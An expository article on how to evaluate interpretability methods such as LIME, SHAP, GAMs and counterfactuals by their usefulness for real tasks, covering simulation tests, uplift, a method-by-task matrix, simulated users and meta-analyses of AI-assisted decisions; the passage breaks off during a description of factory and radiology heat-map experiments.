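# How Well Interpretability Methods Serve Real Tasks, for Different Users and for Global and Local Explanations

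## What does it mean for an explanation to serve a task?

Interpretability researchers try to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. A modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation by reading them. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which produce an account of a model's behaviour for a person, or more recently an AI agent, to use. There is less agreement on what such an account should achieve. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers gave diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability, and often claimed to have it without defining it. A more workable approach is to pick a job that somebody has to do and check whether they do it better with the explanation.

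Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and a rejected applicant wants to know what would have got the loan approved. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example of an explanation that answers this question. It tells the applicant that their income was £30,000 and that the bank would have made the loan if it had been £45,000. The applicant can then try to reach the higher income, or contest the decision if the £30,000 figure is wrong.

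A loan officer must decide whether to accept a recommendation about an applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, suggests showing the officer similar earlier applicants whose loans the bank approved. These examples would do little for an applicant the bank turned down. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a refusal is justified by the applicant's resemblance to "Person B", and says that this explanation might help an engineer but has almost no value to an applicant.

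A fairness auditor, meanwhile, may not care about any single application. The auditor wants to know whether the model treats some groups, such as women or people from certain neighbourhoods, worse across the whole loan book, and an income threshold or a handful of similar customers won't show that. So the same model needs at least three explanations. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) accordingly defines a relevant interpretation as one that gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem.

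### Why accuracy is not enough

An accuracy figure would not be enough for any of the three. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they have specified the problem incompletely. The bank can train a model to predict defaults, but it cannot fully define fair lending, because some of what people mean by fairness is too abstract to encode and some biases only come to light afterwards. Safety is also hard to specify, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. The chosen target may also leave out part of the goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.

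Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as when they estimate a missile's position. They cannot do that for a consideration they left out of the problem. Lipton, who makes much the same argument, cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them, and it could not have foreseen this from the model's good score on past records.

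By the same reasoning, some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, all of which run without human intervention. Either mistakes have no serious consequences, or engineers have studied the problem and validated the system in use so thoroughly that people trust it despite its imperfections. The ad server seems the weakest example, since one that showed well-paid jobs mainly to men would belong in the fairness case. The argument also establishes only that a gap exists. A given explanation may not help anyone understand that gap, so it needs testing.

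### Local and global explanations

A local explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output, and a global explanation is an account of how it behaves across many inputs. The applicant and the loan officer are asking for local explanations, and the auditor is asking for a global one. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect this pattern to be fairly general, with local explanations used to justify specific decisions and global ones used to detect bias or to answer scientific questions, such as which features govern the formation of galaxies.

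It is risky to read a local explanation as a global one, or the reverse. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature that matters locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. A recent bankruptcy might decide one application but be so rare that it hardly affects the model's behaviour over the whole portfolio. The two can also work together. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an interview study in which people with a stake in AI systems needed both, and it sometimes helped to tie the global explanation to particular cases.

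### The main families of method

Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The parts might be income and debt for a loan, or pixels for an X-ray, where the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of one input (for a text, by deleting words) and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The few weights in that linear model are the explanation. In their illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

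*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's average prediction and a particular prediction among the input features. Suppose the average chance of approval is 60% and this applicant gets 35%. Learning the income first might move the expected prediction from 60% to 45%, and learning the debt would then move it to 35%. In the opposite order, the debt might move it from 60% to 40% and the income from 40% to 35%. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so income receives −10 points and debt −15, which add up to the difference of −25.

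LIME and SHAP both approximate or summarise a model from outside. A generalised additive model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve that the model has learned for a single feature, and g adapts the sum to the kind of outcome, such as a yes-or-no decision. Plotting the curve for age, for instance, gives a global explanation of what the model does with age. Reading one person's value off every curve and adding the values up gives a local explanation. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which makes them more accurate and a little harder to read.

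A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, like the £45,000 income above. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues think several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single nearest one, partly because people can change some facts about themselves and not others. The bank can give a counterfactual explanation without disclosing how the model works inside. Example-based explanations point to other cases instead. In Lipton's example, the explanation is that a model classifies a tumour as malignant because the model treats it as similar to certain other tumours.

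Concept-based explanations use familiar ideas, such as "striped", instead of pixels. They draw on the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents one such method, TCAV. A user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and a linear classifier learns to tell their activations apart, which gives a direction that represents stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The explanation is global because this one number covers the whole class.

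Other tools interpret the activations of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations into a small number of active features, which can then be described individually. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one model turns an activation into text, another tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards a close match. The text can still be wrong, and sometimes mentions details that were not in the original conversation. These tools are usually meant for auditors looking for something a model does not reveal. Researchers test them in auditing games, where they train a behaviour into a model and an investigator tries to discover it with and without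 the tool. For example, Karvonen and colleagues use a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluating this many methods requires a definition of what counts as working. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three levels, from the most realistic to the cheapest.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the intended users on the real task. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors use it to diagnose patients and measure how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the method compared with explanations written by humans, which is a demanding baseline. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence available. Its main drawback is that it takes experts' time, and the result strictly covers only one application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021),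 a survey of methods for language-processing models, reports that, for these reasons, researchers in that field rarely use it.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or study explanations under time pressure in an invented setting where the experimenter controls everything else. Recruiting is easier and cheaper, so the study can be larger. But a method that helps these participants with an invented task may not help a loan officer review real applications.

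Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula, rather than people, to score an explanation. The formula might count how many features the explanation uses, on the theory that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Many formulas are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. Murdoch and colleagues call this descriptive accuracy. These tests are quick and anyone can repeat them, but somebody must first show that explanations with better scores are more useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the tests mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

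Their rule for choosing among the levels is that the claim should match the evaluation. Researchers who claim that an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. A faithfulness score alone cannot support that claim.

### Simulation tests and uplift

The most common human-grounded tests measure how well people can predict a model's behavior. In forward simulation, a user sees an input, with or without an explanation, and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and the model's output for it. In the original proposal, the user then says what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) changed the task so that the experimenter edits the input and the user predicts the new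 output, which is easier to run at scale.

Some explanations contain the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who can read it will pass a forward test on that same input. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal had users study explanations for one set of examples and make forward predictions on another. The users made those predictions twice, first after seeing the study examples without explanations and again after seeing them with explanations.

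That first round supplies the baseline, the condition in which the user has everything except the explanation. Uplift is performance with the explanation minus performance at the baseline. Two invented results show why it matters:

- Method A: 82% correct with the explanation, 81% without it. Uplift: 1 point.
- Method B: 66% correct with the explanation, 51% without it. Uplift: 15 points.

Anyone who saw only the first figure in each line would choose method A, which contributed next to nothing.

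Real studies have the same problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a judge had to say whether a forecasting model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to its inputs. The judge was right 57.9% of the time with SHAP values and a written explanation, and 53.3% with SHAP values alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The difference between the two SHAP conditions was too small to rule out chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human users. These simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets before they had seen any explanation, or even any example of the behaviour of the model being explained, mostly by solving the underlying classification task themselves.

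Uplift can also be large. On a dataset of personal records where the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, Hase and Bansal measured an average baseline accuracy of 70.74%, and LIME added 11.25 points. On film reviews, LIME added 0.99 points to a baseline of 62.67%, which is well within the noise. Uplift can even be negative, when an explanation misleads its reader.

If a task gives users the AI's prediction, the baseline for measuring an explanation's benefit has to include that prediction. A loan officer who sees a good model's score may well decide better than one who does not, but that improvement comes from the score. The fair comparison is between an officer with the file and the score and an officer with the file, the score and the explanation. Studies also measure performance in different units, such as percentage correct or points on a scale. Reviewers who want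 to combine their results often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.

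## What does a table of methods against tasks show?

An uplift score covers one method on one task. Anyone choosing a method for a new task would want to compare many such scores, and in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting them in a matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry records how well people performed the task with that method. The entries would be narrow, such as how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors in the United States identify pneumonia patients under 30.

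The matrix could also show which tasks resemble each other. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare preventing medical errors at the bedside with spotting inappropriate language on social media. The subjects differ, but both tasks require a fairly quick decision about one case. A scientist looking for the main patterns in a large biological dataset has a more abstract goal and may spend days on the output. A method that works at the bedside may therefore be more likely to help a social media moderator than the scientist.

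### What tasks and methods may have in common

Doshi-Velez and Kim list four properties that might make different tasks need similar explanations. One is scope, meaning whether the user needs a local or a global explanation. Another is incompleteness, which can be slight or severe and can lie in the inputs, constraints, costs or elsewhere. For example, one person may want to check an exact list of sensor readings that would make a self-driving car leave the road by 10 centimetres. Someone else may want to know whether the car drives safely in towns, but have no full list of what that involves.

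The time a user has also matters. A plant operator has to understand an explanation quickly, while somebody investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. The last property is the user's expertise. People group information into units they already know, so a clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions. Experts may also prefer a larger model over a smaller, more opaque one if the larger model confirms facts they know.

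For methods, Doshi-Velez and Kim start from "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature such as a pixel, a meaningful feature such as "chair", or a whole example. The number of chunks also matters, but it is hard to compare across these forms because one example can hold far more information than one feature. Structure affects how much a reader must handle at once, since a rule or hierarchy can define one new unit that stands for several old ones. The last two properties are how the chunks combine (for instance, whether more of a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction) and how the explanation expresses uncertainty.

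These are all hypotheses that researchers could test one at a time on simplified tasks, for example by giving some participants ten seconds with an explanation and others ten minutes. That would cost much less than filling the matrix, because every cell needs a study in a real application.

### Predicting an empty cell

A matrix with 20 tasks and 15 methods has 300 cells, and nobody is likely to pay for 300 studies with doctors and lawyers. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest borrowing a technique from recommender systems, which use the ratings that viewers have already given to predict how much somebody will like a film they have not seen. They give no formula, but a common one is

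score(t,m) = overall mean + task effect(t) + method effect(m) + Σₖ u(t,k) · v(m,k)

Here score(t,m) is the uplift from method m on task t, and the overall mean is the average uplift in the table. The task effect is positive if explanations of every kind help more than usual with this task, and the method effect is positive if this method helps more than usual with every task.

The last term lets the ranking of methods change from task to task. Without it, the gap between two methods would always equal the difference between their method effects, so the same method would be best on every task. Each k is a hidden factor, u(t,k) is how strongly task t depends on that factor, and v(m,k) is how strongly method m provides it. For example, a factor might be "shows which way the prediction moves when a feature rises". A task that depends on this has a large positive u, and a method that shows it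 has a large positive v, so their product raises the predicted score. If the method's v is negative, the product lowers the predicted score on that task.

A computer calculates all these numbers to fit the filled cells as closely as possible, a method called matrix factorisation. The method doesn't name the factors, so researchers have to look at which tasks score high on the same factor, guess what those tasks share, and check the guess with further experiments.

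To predict an empty cell, the formula combines the task's numbers, estimated from other methods' results on that task, with the method's numbers, estimated from its results on other tasks. Both the task and the method therefore need some existing results. A completely new task has none, so a researcher would have to estimate its u from tasks with similar hypothesised properties (scope, time limit and type of user). Each hidden factor adds one more number for every task and every method, so a table with few entries has too little data to estimate many factors.

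### Narrower tasks

The formula doesn't help if the table's rows are vague. "Debugging" would be a poor row, because a method that reveals one kind of bug may miss another. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) want researchers to treat explanation methods as diagnostic instruments. An X-ray can show a fracture and a heart-rate monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a broad understanding of the patient's health.

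Their taxonomy has methods at the top and uses at the bottom. It sorts the methods by the question they answer:

- Feature attribution: how does the presence or absence of a feature affect the prediction?
- Counterfactual: what low-cost change would lead to the desired prediction?
- Approximation: what simple function behaves like the model in a given region?
- Sample importance: which training examples influenced the prediction, or the model?

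Each of these has a local and a global version, which makes eight groups. The bottom half of the diagram starts with broad goals such as debugging, promoting trust and assisting scientific discovery, which users and researchers then have to divide into target use cases. A cloud fills the space between the two halves because researchers had established so few links between them.

The paper follows a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. Some discussion shows that she suspects the model of recognising a tennis racket by the person holding it. The use case therefore narrows from debugging to spurious correlations, and then to positive correlations between two objects. Chen, Li and colleagues treat negative correlations separately because, when two objects rarely appear together, it is harder to tell whether the model's output for one depends on the other.

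The team then checks that simpler diagnostics do not solve the problem, and picks candidate methods. To test them, it trains some models on data with the correlation and others on data without it. Because the team knows which models are faulty, it can measure how often data scientists identify them with each method's explanations. These measurements fill one row of the table.

The taxonomy also separates LIME from SHAP, although many researchers call both feature attribution because both give every feature a score. Chen, Li and colleagues put LIME under approximation because its scores are the coefficients of a simple model fitted near the input. They warn against reading SHAP's scores as coefficients, since SHAP does not guarantee that they will behave like coefficients. An experiment published the following year shows how much this can matter.

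### A small table from human results

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that measured human accuracy on three tasks, which is enough for a small table. Valerie Chen is the first author of both papers.

The first row, forward simulation, gives the income results from Hase and Bansal, who tested 32 trained undergraduates. One method they evaluated was Anchors, which finds if-then rules under which the model's prediction very probably stays the same.

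Chen, Johnson and colleagues ran the other two studies themselves on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, with 20 workers in each condition. In the counterfactual reasoning task, workers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and said whether making it longer would raise the price. Those who received an explanation also saw an importance score for each measurement. In the missing-value task, workers looked at plots describing how a model predicted people's incomes and judged whether the system had a bug. To create the bug, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners in the training data with the average, 38, as careless handling of missing data might. In both studies, workers answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

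The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 95% margins. GAM stands for generalised additive model.

| Task | No explanation | LIME | SHAP | GAM | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 70.7 ± 6.9 | 81.9 ± 8.8 | – | – | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 48.6 ± 5.6 | 69.4 ± 12.4 | 41.4 ± 6.1 | 45.7 ± 7.2 | – |
| Missing-value bug | 40.7 ± 5.2 | 48.0 ± 5.4 | 67.4 ± 11.5 | 64.4 ± 7.2 | – |

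In the bottom row, workers without an explanation still saw the model's predictions. Subtracting the first column from the others gives the uplift in percentage points:

| Task | LIME | SHAP | GAM | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | +11.2 ± 8.8 | – | – | +5.1 ± 8.5 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | +20.8 ± 13.6 | −7.2 ± 8.3 | −2.9 ± 9.1 | – |
| Missing-value bug | +7.3 ± 7.5 | +26.7 ± 12.6 | +23.7 ± 8.9 | – |

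For the two crowd-work tasks, each margin here is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two original margins, a reasonable approximation for separate groups of people. Hase and Bansal calculated the forward-simulation margins for the change in accuracy itself, so those did not need combining.

The label of that first row is slightly misleading, because Hase and Bansal's income figures combine forward simulation with counterfactual simulation, in which users predict the output for an edited input. For forward simulation alone, averaged over income records and film reviews, LIME's uplift was only 5.7 points, with a margin of about 9. So part of the uplift in the only forward-simulation entry that looks clearly positive may come from counterfactual simulation.

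In the other two rows, LIME scored 28.0 points higher than SHAP for counterfactual reasoning but 19.4 points lower for finding the bug. Both differences were statistically significant at the 0.05 level, though the bug result was only narrowly so (p = 0.041, against p = 0.0017 for counterfactual reasoning). With 20 people per condition, the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

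A table that gave only the uplifts would also make LIME look mildly useful in the bug task, because it would hide the low baseline. About half of the systems were faulty, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy, and workers who saw only the predictions did worse than that. LIME raised accuracy by 7.3 points to 48.0%, which is no better than guessing. SHAP and GAM raised it well above 50%.

Averaging across tasks hides most of these differences. Over the two crowd-work tasks, the mean uplift is 14.1 points for LIME, 10.4 for GAM and 9.8 for SHAP, but LIME did worst of the three on missing-value bugs. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that LIME is slightly better overall and might choose it to look for those bugs. Including the first row would make the comparison even less fair, since LIME would be averaged over three tasks and SHAP over only two.

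The factorisation formula keeps the information that the average loses. For LIME and SHAP on these two tasks, the overall mean is 11.9 points. The task effects are −5.1 for counterfactual reasoning and +5.1 for the bug, and the method effects are +2.15 for LIME and −2.15 for SHAP. That leaves 11.85 points for the hidden factor to add or subtract in each cell. LIME on counterfactual reasoning, for example, is

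11.9 − 5.1 + 2.15 + 11.85 = 20.8

So the match between task and method matters more than five times as much as the general difference between the methods.

These numbers can also illustrate how a prediction would work. Suppose nobody had tried GAM on the missing-value bug. Its uplift in counterfactual reasoning was −2.9, 9.7 points below the average of LIME and SHAP on that task. If GAM is a poor method in general, we would predict that it also falls 9.7 points below the bug task's average of 17.0, at 7.3. If GAM instead supplies the wrong kind of information for counterfactual reasoning, as SHAP appears to, we would predict that it scores 9.7 points above the bug task's average, at 26.7. The actual result was 23.7. A single entry for GAM could not have shown in advance which explanation was right, and a table would need several results per method to do so.

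### Why LIME and SHAP change places

The furniture question is whether the price will go up if the length goes up, which is a question about slope. LIME fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near the item, and the coefficient for length is the slope of that line. If it is positive, a slightly longer item should cost more. SHAP instead estimates how much of the gap between this item's price and the average price is due to its length.

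Chen, Johnson and colleagues chose price formulas for which the answers come apart. In one version, the price is a part that depends on height, plus 30, minus the squared distance between the length and some ideal length. If the ideal is 12.5, the part that depends on length is

−(length − 12.5)²

Lengths in the data spread evenly over five units on either side of the ideal, so the length part of the price averages about −8.3. Items of length 11.5 and 13.5 are each one unit from the ideal and lose only 1, which is 7.3 better than average, so SHAP gives length a score of +7.3 for both. The order in which the features become known makes no difference here, because height and length vary independently and their effects add up. However, the slope is −2 × (length − 12.5), which is +2 for the shorter item and −2 for the longer one, so lengthening them slightly raises the price of the shorter item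 and lowers the price of the longer one.

| Length | SHAP score | Slope | Effect of a small increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | +7.3 | +2 | Price rises |
| 13.5 | +7.3 | −2 | Price falls |

The signs can even disagree, as when an item 3.5 units shorter than the ideal gets a SHAP score of −3.9 although making it longer would raise its price. In about half of the questions, the researchers also turned the curve upside down, so workers could not succeed by learning that extra length always raises the price of short items. LIME's coefficient still shows how length affects price in these cases, as long as it describes a small enough region. A line fitted across both sides of the peak would be nearly flat and would reveal little about the effect on either side.

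GAM has the same problem as SHAP. For a single item, it gives the height of the length curve at that point, and the curve can be high there whether it is rising or falling. This probably explains why the two methods did about equally badly. The comparison is slightly uneven because the GAM explained its own predictions, while LIME and SHAP explained a different kind of model, since the SHAP software did not support the GAM.

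SHAP and GAM provide the kind of information that helps people find the missing-value bug. Workers saw each attribute's scores plotted against its values for 1,000 people. When many high earners have a recorded age of 38, the model learns to predict high incomes at exactly that age, so the contribution of age should stand out there on the plot. The paper does not explain why LIME did so poorly, but the reason is probably that a line fitted over a range of ages smooths out an irregularity at one of them.

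Chen, Johnson and colleagues took the furniture question from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which argues more broadly that scores like SHAP's do not match the uses people propose for them, except in narrow settings. A mathematical result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points the same way. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that, for moderately complex models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

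Bilodeau and colleagues also find that running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. Anyone with access to the model could answer the furniture question by entering a slightly longer item and looking at the new price. The crowd workers couldn't do this, so the table shows that LIME beats SHAP on this task, but not that people with access to the model need either method.

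### Filling cells with simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues ran the crowd-work studies mainly to check a cheaper procedure, which they call SimEvals. For each cell of the table, they train a small neural network to act as a simulated user. Chen, Li and colleagues had already suggested simulated tests of this general kind, with an expert defining success for each task. A SimEval works in three steps:

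1. The researchers generate questions whose answers they know. For the missing-value bug, they draw many samples from the income data, corrupt about half of them, train a model on each and compute the explanations.
2. They train the simulated user on some of these questions, giving it the same information that a person would see, along with the right answers. This corresponds to the practice questions in a human study.
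3. They test it on 250 new questions. Its accuracy indicates how much the explanation and the other information reveal about the answer.

The simulated user learns from examples how to read explanations, so nobody has to program a rule for it. But if every furniture question used the same price formula, the network could memorise where the price rises and ignore the explanation. The researchers therefore used a new formula and a new model for each question.

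The next table gives simulated accuracy as a percentage. In the first two rows, the simulated user trained on 1,000 questions. In the third row, each question contained 1,000 people's records.

| Task | No explanation | LIME | SHAP | GAM | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 88.7 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 93.7 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 60.3 | 99.7 | 64.9 | 63.5 | – |
| Missing-value bug | 67.3 | 75.9 | 100 | 100 | – |

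The simulated results resemble the human ones. LIME stands out in counterfactual reasoning, and SHAP and GAM stand out on the bug task. In forward simulation, LIME beats Anchors and Anchors beats no explanation, as with people. The simulation also gives forward-simulation values for SHAP and GAM, which the human table lacks.

The forward-simulation agreement is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests. Unlike the people in Hase and Bansal's forward tests, the simulated user received LIME's explanation of the input it had to answer for, including the predicted output. When it received only LIME's weights, it scored 96.3%, still above the 88.7% baseline.

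The two orders also differ on one task, counterfactual reasoning. The simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's averages were in the reverse order, but none of the differences between those averages was statistically significant. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to pay attention only to significant gaps between simulated scores.

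*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which uses language models as simulated users, gives a condition that shows why large gaps are safer. A simulator can score far higher than people and still rank two methods correctly, provided that its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between them in human performance. In counterfactual reasoning, the SimEval was 30.3 points too high for LIME and 11.7 too high for no explanation. The difference between those errors, 18.6 points, is less than the human gap of 20.8, so LIME stays ahead. For SHAP, the SimEval was 23.5 points too high. This exceeds the error for no explanation by 11.8 points, more than the human gap of 7.2, and the order flips. Checking the condition requires human results, but a larger human gap leaves more room for error.

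An error of 30 points is also too large for simulated accuracy to serve as a forecast of human accuracy. The simulated user measures whether the information is present, while a person also has to learn how to use it from a few practice questions. With LIME, many workers learned to do this and others did not. Their individual scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points, compared with 13 for workers who had no explanation. In pilot studies, people struggled when the furniture had three or more measurements, so the researchers reduced the number to two.

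The wording of the instructions also affected how participants interpreted the scores. An early version described a positive score as meaning that the measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants thought this meant that increasing the measurement would increase the price, which is right for LIME but often wrong for SHAP. The final version gave much less detail so that people would learn from the feedback. A simulated user does not read instructions, so changing them could change the human entry in a cell without changing the simulated one.

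SimEvals do not check faithfulness either. A simulated user could score well with an explanation that misdescribes the model, if the explanation contains a pattern that gives away the answer. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness separately, and intend SimEvals for choosing which methods to test on people.

Speed is an advantage for that purpose, because researchers can try variations that would each otherwise require another human study. The simulated user's accuracy on the missing-value bug was 100% with both SHAP and GAM when at least 20% of the high earners had a false age, but it fell to 81.3% with SHAP and 58.7% with GAM when the share was 5%. A row labelled "missing-value bug" should therefore include the bug's severity.

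Another variation used a different bug, in which two features carry the same information. Kumar and colleagues show how this can distort SHAP scores. In the earlier loan example, income received −10 points and debt −15. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of the debt column, one common version of the calculation gives −8.3 to income and −8.3 to each debt column. The total is still −25, but income now looks as important as either debt column. In the SimEvals, accuracy with SHAP rose from 74.7% when the two features matched in 10% of records to 99.7% when they matched in 90%. Accuracy with GAM reached only 71.9% at 90% and varied widely between runs. SHAP and GAM performed almost the same on missing values, so a table with a single row for "data bugs" would hide how much they differ on this one.

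Simulations can also give reason to leave a method out. In a test with photographs of dogs, the simulated user had to detect whether the model had been trained on scrambled breed labels. It was right more than 95% of the time when it saw the photograph and the model's prediction, but 50% to 65% of the time when it saw the photograph and a saliency map. In an earlier study, people also spotted the label errors from the prediction and made little use of the map.

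## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's prediction alone?

Studies of AI-assisted decisions can measure the combined effect of a prediction and an explanation by comparing people who get both with people who get no help. Comparing the first group with people who get only the prediction measures what the explanation adds.

### What the pooled studies found

Haag (2026) pooled results for both comparisons in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study measured how often people made the correct decision.

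| Comparison | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In one of the pooled experiments, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.52 would be a little under 6 points and an effect of 0.09 would be 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction. The exact share is unclear because the two rows draw on different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

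The estimate in the second row may even be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, and the most common problem was too little information about how researchers assigned people to groups. In the low-risk studies, the uplift from explanations was only 0.05, which is not statistically significant. The interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so these studies are compatible with a small benefit as well as with none. The uplift was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies.

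The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). The uplift was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The choice of method may still matter for a particular task. LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution in Haag's scheme, but their ranking reversed between the furniture task and the bug task, which an average over many tasks would hide.

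The 68 estimates also varied more than chance would explain, but five of them caused most of this variation. Without those five, the average was almost the same, at 0.10. A few settings seem to produce unusual results, but explanations make little difference in most others.

Haag's figures apply to a fairly narrow kind of study. The analysis left out:

- studies without a control group
- studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, since they could carry over what they had learned
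- tasks with no right-or-wrong outcome, such as estimating a price
- tasks in which people predicted the model's output, which rules out forward simulation
- studies that showed explanations only after the decision, to teach people for later cases.

The 0.09 estimate therefore applies to people deciding cases with an AI's advice, not to debugging, auditing or learning from a model. In the "AI alone" condition, only some studies showed a confidence score with the prediction.

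*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar result with less data. It found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but found no effect of the explanations compared with predictions alone. It covered nine articles, which Haag thinks was probably too few for such a small effect to reach significance.

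### Following the AI and overruling it

An explanation can improve decisions by persuading people to follow the AI when it is right, or by helping them overrule it when it is wrong. For a decision with two options, these add up to a simple formula:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × o

Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, f is how often people follow it when it is right, and o is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one.

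Suppose people follow the AI 85% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. An explanation makes the AI more convincing, and these figures rise to 92% and 60%. People now overrule only 40% of its errors, so with an AI that is right in 80% of cases their accuracy is

0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 81.6%

The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
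|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 78% | 67.5% |
| Prediction and explanation | 81.6% | 66% |

The same explanation improves decisions with one model and worsens them with the other, even though it affects people in the same way. The gains and losses balance when the AI is right about 59% of the time, because people gain 7 points when the AI is correct and lose 10 when it is wrong.

In the first column, accuracy rises even though people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped anyone judge the AI. Haag summarises an experiment with beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions in which people were more likely to accept the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was accurate. Studies are more informative when they report separately how often people follow correct advice and how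 often they overrule wrong advice.

### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They ran two randomised experiments on real inspection tasks, and the control group in both had the AI's score.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group had only these aids, and the other also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Again, one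 group saw a score and the other saw a score with a heat map.

The main measure was balanced accuracy. In the factory, this was the average of the share of defective boards workers rejected and the share of good boards they approved, so the few defective boards counted as much as the many good ones.

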